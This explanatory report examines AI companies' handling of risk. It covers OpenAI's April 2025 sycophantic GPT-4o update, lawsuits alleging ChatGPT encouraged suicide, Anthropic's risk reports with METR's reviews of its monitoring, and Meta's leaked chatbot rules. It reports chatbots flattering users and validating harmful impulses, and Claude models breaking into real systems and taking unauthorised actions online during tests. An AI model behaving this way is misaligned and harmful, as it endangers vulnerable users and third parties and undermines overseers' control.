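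OpenAI also argued that GPT-4o "has been safely used by hundreds of millions of people", but this was a weak argument because the company was in no position to know. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reported that even in early 2025 the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress.

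More testing time would probably not have prevented the harm that users later reported. The framework's tests mainly covered whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and a chatbot could pass all of them and still be bad for a lonely teenager. Persuasion was the risk in the framework closest to this kind of harm, and in mid-April 2025 OpenAI dropped it from the framework's critical risks. One critic told Fortune (2025) that "persuasion may be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children". Ten days after the date on the new framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

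### The April 2025 update

OpenAI changes the model behind ChatGPT every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers show a general language model examples of ideal answers, then have it answer many more prompts and score the results. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

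A small change in the weight given to user approval can have a large effect. For example, an honest answer might score 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.69. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70, and training will push the model towards flattery wherever the scores follow this pattern.

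Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good test results. It went with the test results and completed the release on 25 April.

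Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

On 2 May the company published its explanation and called the launch "the wrong call". It admitted that the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It promised to block future launches over similar problems even when the metrics looked good.

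A week after the release, OpenAI published an unusually frank account of what went wrong. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agreed with its central point in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* He wrote that the company had not run the right tests and so did not know that the model was disobeying its goals. If he is right, OpenAI was careless but did not hide a known problem. Anthropic had already built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

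### What reporters added

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval. Their account broadly matches OpenAI's but differs on three points.

OpenAI wrote that it had launched the update because of "positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Four employees told the *Times* that one of those signals was that users of this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests measure, so the company did not entirely hide this. But a reader of the post would think that users had simply preferred the answers, when OpenAI had also considered engagement.

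OpenAI also wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Even so, "slightly off" seems to understate the team's view that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people with over-the-top language.

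OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced responses". That version, GG, dated from late March and may well have been more balanced than HH. But it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly complained made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

Some staff had worried for years. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI sold its technology to Replika, an app for making AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her concern about Replika, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they like. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger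 said that some of the harm from later chatbots "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted by ziyunli, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o with a method it called "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers, and OpenAI trained the model on which one they preferred. Some staff also warned against overusing these signals, but engineers continued to rely on them.

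In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was revealing secrets of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon said the messages "got it on our radar". Company leaders therefore had a sign of trouble about a month before they released HH, though the emails were about strange beliefs, not suicide.

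### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, at first for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. According to the chat logs they quote, ChatGPT urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family and gave him practical information about suicide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it also sometimes suggested a crisis line.

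The logs are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but the parents' account of what happened inside OpenAI is an allegation, and much of it in their *First Amended Complaint* comes from newspapers. They cite press reports for the one-week safety review and quote the employee who told the *Post* that "we basically failed at the process", which repeats the 2024 stories without confirming them. They also allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time, whereas the source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues said it was Murati who refused. They blame the launch for the resignations of Sutskever and Leike, but Sutskever had stopped coming to work six months earlier and Leike had complained of months of friction.

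Another difficulty is that Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update played no part in his death, though GG may have contributed. By the time he died, GPT-4o had also changed a good deal from the model that staff had tested in a hurry the previous spring.

The complaint makes a better argument about how OpenAI tested the model. In OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but 73.5% when each test was a conversation with several turns. The parents infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although it had built the model for long conversations. The 73.5% seems to come from one of OpenAI's harder benchmarks, which the company says it built around cases its models were still getting wrong, so some of the drop may not be due to the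 length of the conversations. Even so, a perfect score on single questions would have been little evidence of how GPT-4o would respond to a teenager who was sending hundreds of messages a day.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It wrote that it had learned this "over time", which the parents take to mean that it had hidden a known defect. The phrase does not show when the company found out. That date matters most, because if staff knew before April 2025, they kept quiet about a danger to people who were then using the product.

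The Raines also accuse OpenAI of deliberately weakening its rules. Its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The Model Spec of May 2024, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, instructed it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". The parents argue that OpenAI wanted to keep people talking. But the older rule covered requests for harmful content, while the newer one covered conversations with people in distress, whom ChatGPT was also supposed to encourage to seek support. Abruptly refusing to talk to someone who is suicidal can also do harm. The 2025 version still included the rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", but the logs indicate that ChatGPT did so. OpenAI published these rules, so they are not evidence that its private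 view differed from its public one.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's internal reports showed a sharp rise in conversations about suicide and psychosis after May 2024. Of the allegations, this one bears most directly on what the company knew privately. The Raines make it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they think something is true but do not yet have proof. It conflicts with the *Times* account, in which nobody was searching for such conversations.

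Both versions may be partly right. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents argue that OpenAI had the technology to detect dangerous conversations and send them to a human reviewer, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material. A company can hold data showing a problem without anyone having looked at it. If this happened at OpenAI, the company would be negligent, perhaps badly so, but it would have had no private assessment that its public statements contradicted.

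### The suits that followed

On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the California cases so they could share discovery. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counted 12. The lawyers' request described eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling was about whether the federal case should wait for the state ones, not who was to blame for the deaths.

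Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight more suits from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week in October. The eight states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent investigations.

By 1 December 2026 the San Francisco group had grown to 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest cases involves Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about Stoic philosophy and did not end the exchange when his son mentioned suicide. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model eight months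 before he died, so if the allegation is true, the problem did not end with GPT-4o.

OpenAI's main legal defence in these cases is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. In the United States, a company that makes a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the company was careful, but people who sue over a service generally have to prove carelessness. If OpenAI wins this point, the families will depend much more on its internal records to show what its staff knew and ignored.

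In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence would be harder to use against the Raines, because their son told ChatGPT what he was thinking. It is still unclear, though, whether anyone at OpenAI saw his messages.

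The public has learned about OpenAI's internal discussions of these harms mostly from reporters and the company's own posts. Discovery could reveal more, as it did in Musk's lawsuit.

### 1.2 million people a week

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, again about 1.2 million, show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. One person can appear in more than one group, so the three figures can't be added together.

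OpenAI warned that its system for spotting rare conversations produces false alarms. If 0.1% of users are planning suicide, and the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it will flag 0.15% of users. That would be 1.2 million people when the true number is 800,000, and nearly half of the flags would be mistakes. OpenAI's estimate could also be too low, because it cannot include people who never mention their plans to ChatGPT.

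The figure provides very little evidence about whether ChatGPT causes suicidal thoughts. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are thinking about suicide, and some of them will tell a chatbot that is always available. ChatGPT could be talking to 1.2 million such people a week even if it harmed none of them or helped most of them. To find an effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it.

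OpenAI came closest to this with a month-long study of 981 people, run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. But unhappy people may also use it more, so the result does not show which came first. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Such cases can show that the chatbot made things worse for a particular person, but not how often that happens.

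The most useful figure would be how many of the 1.2 million people got a harmful answer. A rate of 1% would mean 12,000 people a week, and 0.01% would mean 120. OpenAI estimated that bad answers in these conversations had fallen by 65%, but did not publish the starting rate. It did report that its newest model gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide. The remaining 9% cannot be applied to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

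The tests are still useful for comparing models. Clinicians rated 630 answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 52% fewer bad answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the three subjects they rated, so the exact figure is doubtful. The result is OpenAI's own evidence that GPT-4o, which it had described as safely used by hundreds of millions of people, could have been much safer. Long conversations remain hard, and in a 2026 post OpenAI called recognising a risk that emerges gradually "a difficult, long-term challenge".

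### What disclosure changes

In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that a million users a week were talking to ChatGPT about suicide. A leaked memo containing that figure would have been a scandal before then, but now it would matter only if it showed that OpenAI had known the figure for long before publishing it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety team made the estimate after the company released GPT-5 in August, so OpenAI seems to have published it within about three months. Unless discovery turns up an earlier count, the evidence shows at worst that OpenAI spent the previous two and a half years telling the public its product was safe without having measured how many users talked to it about suicide.

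On the day Adam Raine died, Altman defended OpenAI's approach on stage at the TED conference. According to the Raines' complaint, he said that the company learned to build safe systems by releasing them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". This is a defensible way to prepare for more dangerous AI, but it works only if the company collects the feedback, and OpenAI had barely started collecting feedback about suicide.

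OpenAI still had the same commercial incentives when it published the figures. Fortune (2026) reported that many users disliked the more cautious GPT-5, and that some begged Altman to keep GPT-4o when the company moved to shut it down in February 2026. In October 2025, the month of the disclosure, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model was not connecting with users. The attached memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

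Nothing reported from the memo suggests that Turley wanted to remove safeguards, and a company can make a chatbot more appealing without making it flatter people. But return visits were among the measurements that had favoured HH in April. OpenAI publicly described its aim as "healthy engagement", but the goal its employees received in October was a number of users, which a model that flatters people can help to meet.

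## Evidence from Anthropic, Meta and surveys of lab staff

Most of the private documents about AI risk that have become public come from OpenAI. OpenAI may have behaved worse than its competitors, but Musk also sued it, and companies that aren't sued can usually keep their emails private. The lack of such documents from Google DeepMind is therefore weak evidence about what people there think. Some material has also come from Anthropic, which voluntarily gave much of it to an outside reviewer, and from Meta, whose chatbot rules reached the press.

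### Anthropic's rating of its own risk

Anthropic publishes reports on the dangers of its own models. The second, published in August 2026, covers February to July and is 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse.

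Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave several reasons for the "low" rating. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly. It also thought it very unlikely that a model was severely misaligned in most situations without anyone having noticed. If one was, Anthropic thought its safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

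METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report and gave its verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

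An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a company and a reviewer agree for the same reasons. Suppose the company puts the chance that its model is badly misaligned at 2%, the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe at 20%, and the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it at 25%. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. The reviewer puts the same chances at 20%, 1% and 50%, and also gets 0.1%. Then the company trains a far more capable model, and both raise the chance that it could cause a catastrophe to 50%. The company's estimate rises to 0.25%, but the reviewer's rises to 5%.

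METR's position is closer to that reviewer's. It accepted Anthropic's rating for the models of July 2026, but its main reason for doing so gets weaker as models become more capable.

### The examples Anthropic withheld

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues, who had both versions, to think that Anthropic's monitoring, which includes automated checks on what its models do inside the company, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This gap between the private and public accounts concerns safeguards, and it is the best-documented one outside OpenAI.

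Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a public list of holes in its monitoring could help people or models get around it. But readers of the public version were likely to overestimate how well the monitoring worked. A company can avoid this by saying in general terms whether the withheld evidence supports or weakens its claims, which is roughly what METR did on Anthropic's behalf.

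The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on the internal report, and the reviewers had not inspected the monitoring themselves. This is more reason to discount their agreement that the risk was low than to discount their doubts, because Anthropic had an interest in making its safeguards look good but none in inventing failures. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the changes it prompted were minor.

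Anthropic gave METR the access needed for this comparison without being sued. A company that privately thought the risk was much higher than it admitted would probably not have given its internal report to a critic. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with disclosing alarming things it could have kept quiet. The company's report disclosed, for example, that agents had run without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources, and that a production training run had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

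### More access and more redactions

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how likely the company's alignment tests were to reveal a misaligned model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of "very low" risk from AI that automates AI research. By August, Anthropic was calling that risk "low".

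Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and desks, and that it could not veto what they published (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic still had the right to redact, and an assessment METR published on 5 November showed how much this mattered.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted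 for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible for a list of research methods and forecasts. A company worried about a race has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to keep them secret, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

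METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Anthropic had reached a different view from much the same data. This does not mean Anthropic privately believed the models had crossed the threshold, because METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations.

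Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a plan to let METR check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's 20% computing pledge either, because they lack similar figures for OpenAI.

METR's independence has limits too. It took no payment but used free access to Claude for the work, and it admitted that it could lose access if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed all of this itself, which makes the conflicts easier for readers to take into account.

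Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, has a deeper objection to relying on such reviews. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. If she is right, even a reviewer with complete access could only give an expert opinion. Outsiders could trust that opinion more if they could see the evidence for it.

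### What Anthropic told Congress

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but an outside company had misconfigured the test environment and Claude was online. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a critic's list that includes this letter and notes that the company later walked it back.

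Anthropic's public account was less flattering to Claude. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company blamed poor security and two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". It also discussed a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration could not explain the incident.

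The letter may have been literally defensible. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer to finish its assigned test arguably has the goal its testers gave it but pursues it too ruthlessly. Part of the difference may also come from what the company knew when it wrote each statement. But a legislator who read only the letter would have concluded that nothing was wrong with Claude. Altman was also vaguer with senators in 2023 than on his own blog, so comparing what companies tell legislators with what they publish elsewhere is useful even when neither document is secret.

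Anthropic's July disclosure of three incidents was also incomplete, apparently by accident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. It found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and through them identified a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without METR's review, the company might have gone on telling the public that there were three.

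### Anthropic's leaked bill

A private draft of a bill that Anthropic wrote for Congress also leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz said it would have overridden much state law on AI and thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, objected that it also set a very high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

Anthropic had publicly supported California's SB 53. The draft was not necessarily a reversal, though it looked like one, because a company can support a state law while Congress does nothing and still prefer a national one. OpenAI had made the same convenient argument against SB 1047, but Anthropic had already supported a state law when regulation was unpopular. In a long reply to Calvin, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. He agreed that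 it could have handled the draft bill and the letter to Congress better.

Calvin also complained that Anthropic had removed from its safety policy a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. More broadly, he argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays among the leaders. This argument explains why the company would drop such a promise, and Coxon rejected it when he resigned. Only the draft was private, and it was about who should regulate AI. It doesn't suggest that Anthropic thinks AI is more or less dangerous than it says publicly.

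### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false stories about real people if they added a disclaimer.

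Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. The company would not show Reuters the revised document.

The passages do not seem inconsistent with Meta's policies, since they were in the policy and several departments had approved it. A charitable explanation is that few approvers read all 200 pages closely, much as OpenAI's executives may not have read their own exit contracts. The document also warned that the answers it allowed were not necessarily ideal. But somebody wrote an example of how a chatbot could talk to a child in this way, and it got through the review.

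In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would talk about sex with accounts registered to minors. Meta dismissed the newspaper's tests as so contrived that they were hypothetical. But its internal rules at the time permitted romantic conversations with children, so at least part of what the newspaper found was allowed. OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o may also have been too lax, but OpenAI had published them, so critics could object to the wording. Nobody outside Meta could object to its rules until they leaked.

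The leaked chatbot rules are about as strong as leaked evidence gets, because Meta confirmed the text and changed it. They concern a product's safeguards for its users. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the rules don't show whether they privately worried about extinction.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Surveys could show what ordinary employees think, including those who never resign or leak anything. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and a sample of American adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean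 summary, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults.

The survey measured how capable staff expect AI to become, and none of its key findings is about danger. Someone who expects AI to win a Nobel Prize may also expect it to cure cancer and do no harm. The survey also covers only one company, whose staff chose to work on AI and mostly hold a stake in its success. People who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply for jobs there.

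METR accepted that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but nine out of ten staff who answered the survey expect AI to be far more capable within about four years. If they are right, Anthropic will soon have to rely on the safeguards and alignment training that METR found less convincing. The staff may well expect those to improve by then, but the published results don't show whether they expect this.

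### What share of staff have dissented

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. Roughly 25 current and former staff have since criticised its handling of risk, counting the anonymous signatories of the "right to warn" letter and the 12 people who tried to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. That is about 3% of the 2023 workforce, and a smaller share of everyone who has worked there, because OpenAI has hired many more people since. The four people who signed the letter while still employed there equal about 0.5% of the 2023 workforce.

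The list is shorter at Anthropic. Coxon, Sharma and Joe Benton left, while Hubinger and Marks stayed and publicly agreed with Coxon. Since 1,334 people answered the survey, these five are at most 0.4% of the staff. Benton left the safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. He did not co-author METR's October review, but his move is a reason to watch for bias in its later reviews. It also gives METR someone who has seen Anthropic's safeguards from the inside.

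The whole workforce may be the wrong comparison, though, because most employees of an AI company sell software, run servers or write product code, and never see a safety review. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed, and three people who had worked on it, Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner, raised concerns about safety or security. That is about a tenth of the team, even allowing for people who had already left. Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff also left within a few months. Dissent was therefore several times more common among the people whose job was to look for problems than in the company as a whole. They probably knew more than their colleagues, and they were also more worried about AI before they were hired.

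In 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or about 91%, signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The signatures are not good evidence that most staff were content or that the company's critics were a small fringe.

### Why neither count measures private belief

The letter was about who should run OpenAI. Campbell and Sutskever both signed it despite their doubts about the company. Refusing to sign was also awkward, because colleagues could see who had signed and the company's collapse would have destroyed the value of everyone's equity.

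The 700 signatures, from 91% of staff, are consistent with very different levels of distrust in Altman. For a rough calculation, suppose that 99% of the staff who trusted him signed. If nobody who distrusted him signed, about 8% of the staff distrusted him. If 70% of those who distrusted him signed anyway, the figure is about 28%, and if 90% did, it is about 89%. Nobody has measured how many of them signed.

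Public dissent, by contrast, understates concern, because people who speak out can lose a job, friends and sometimes a large amount of money. The 3% who criticised OpenAI is therefore better read as a minimum for the share who were worried. If one in ten worried employees spoke publicly, about 30% were worried, and if half did, about 6% were. The risks of speaking out have also varied between companies, and they fell at OpenAI when it dropped its threat to vested equity.

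The dissenters also had different concerns. Leike complained about computing power, Hitzig about advertising and Coxon about a race towards superintelligence. Counting them shows only how many people were unhappy enough to say so. Some of them may think extinction very unlikely, while Hubinger, who has kept his job, thinks it a serious possibility.

An outside body could get a much better figure by running an anonymous survey of all the staff at several companies. The survey would ask how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they trust their employer's safeguards, and the published results would include how many people refused to answer. The results would still reflect who chooses to work at each company, but they could be used to test Marks's remark that the most senior staff are the most concerned.
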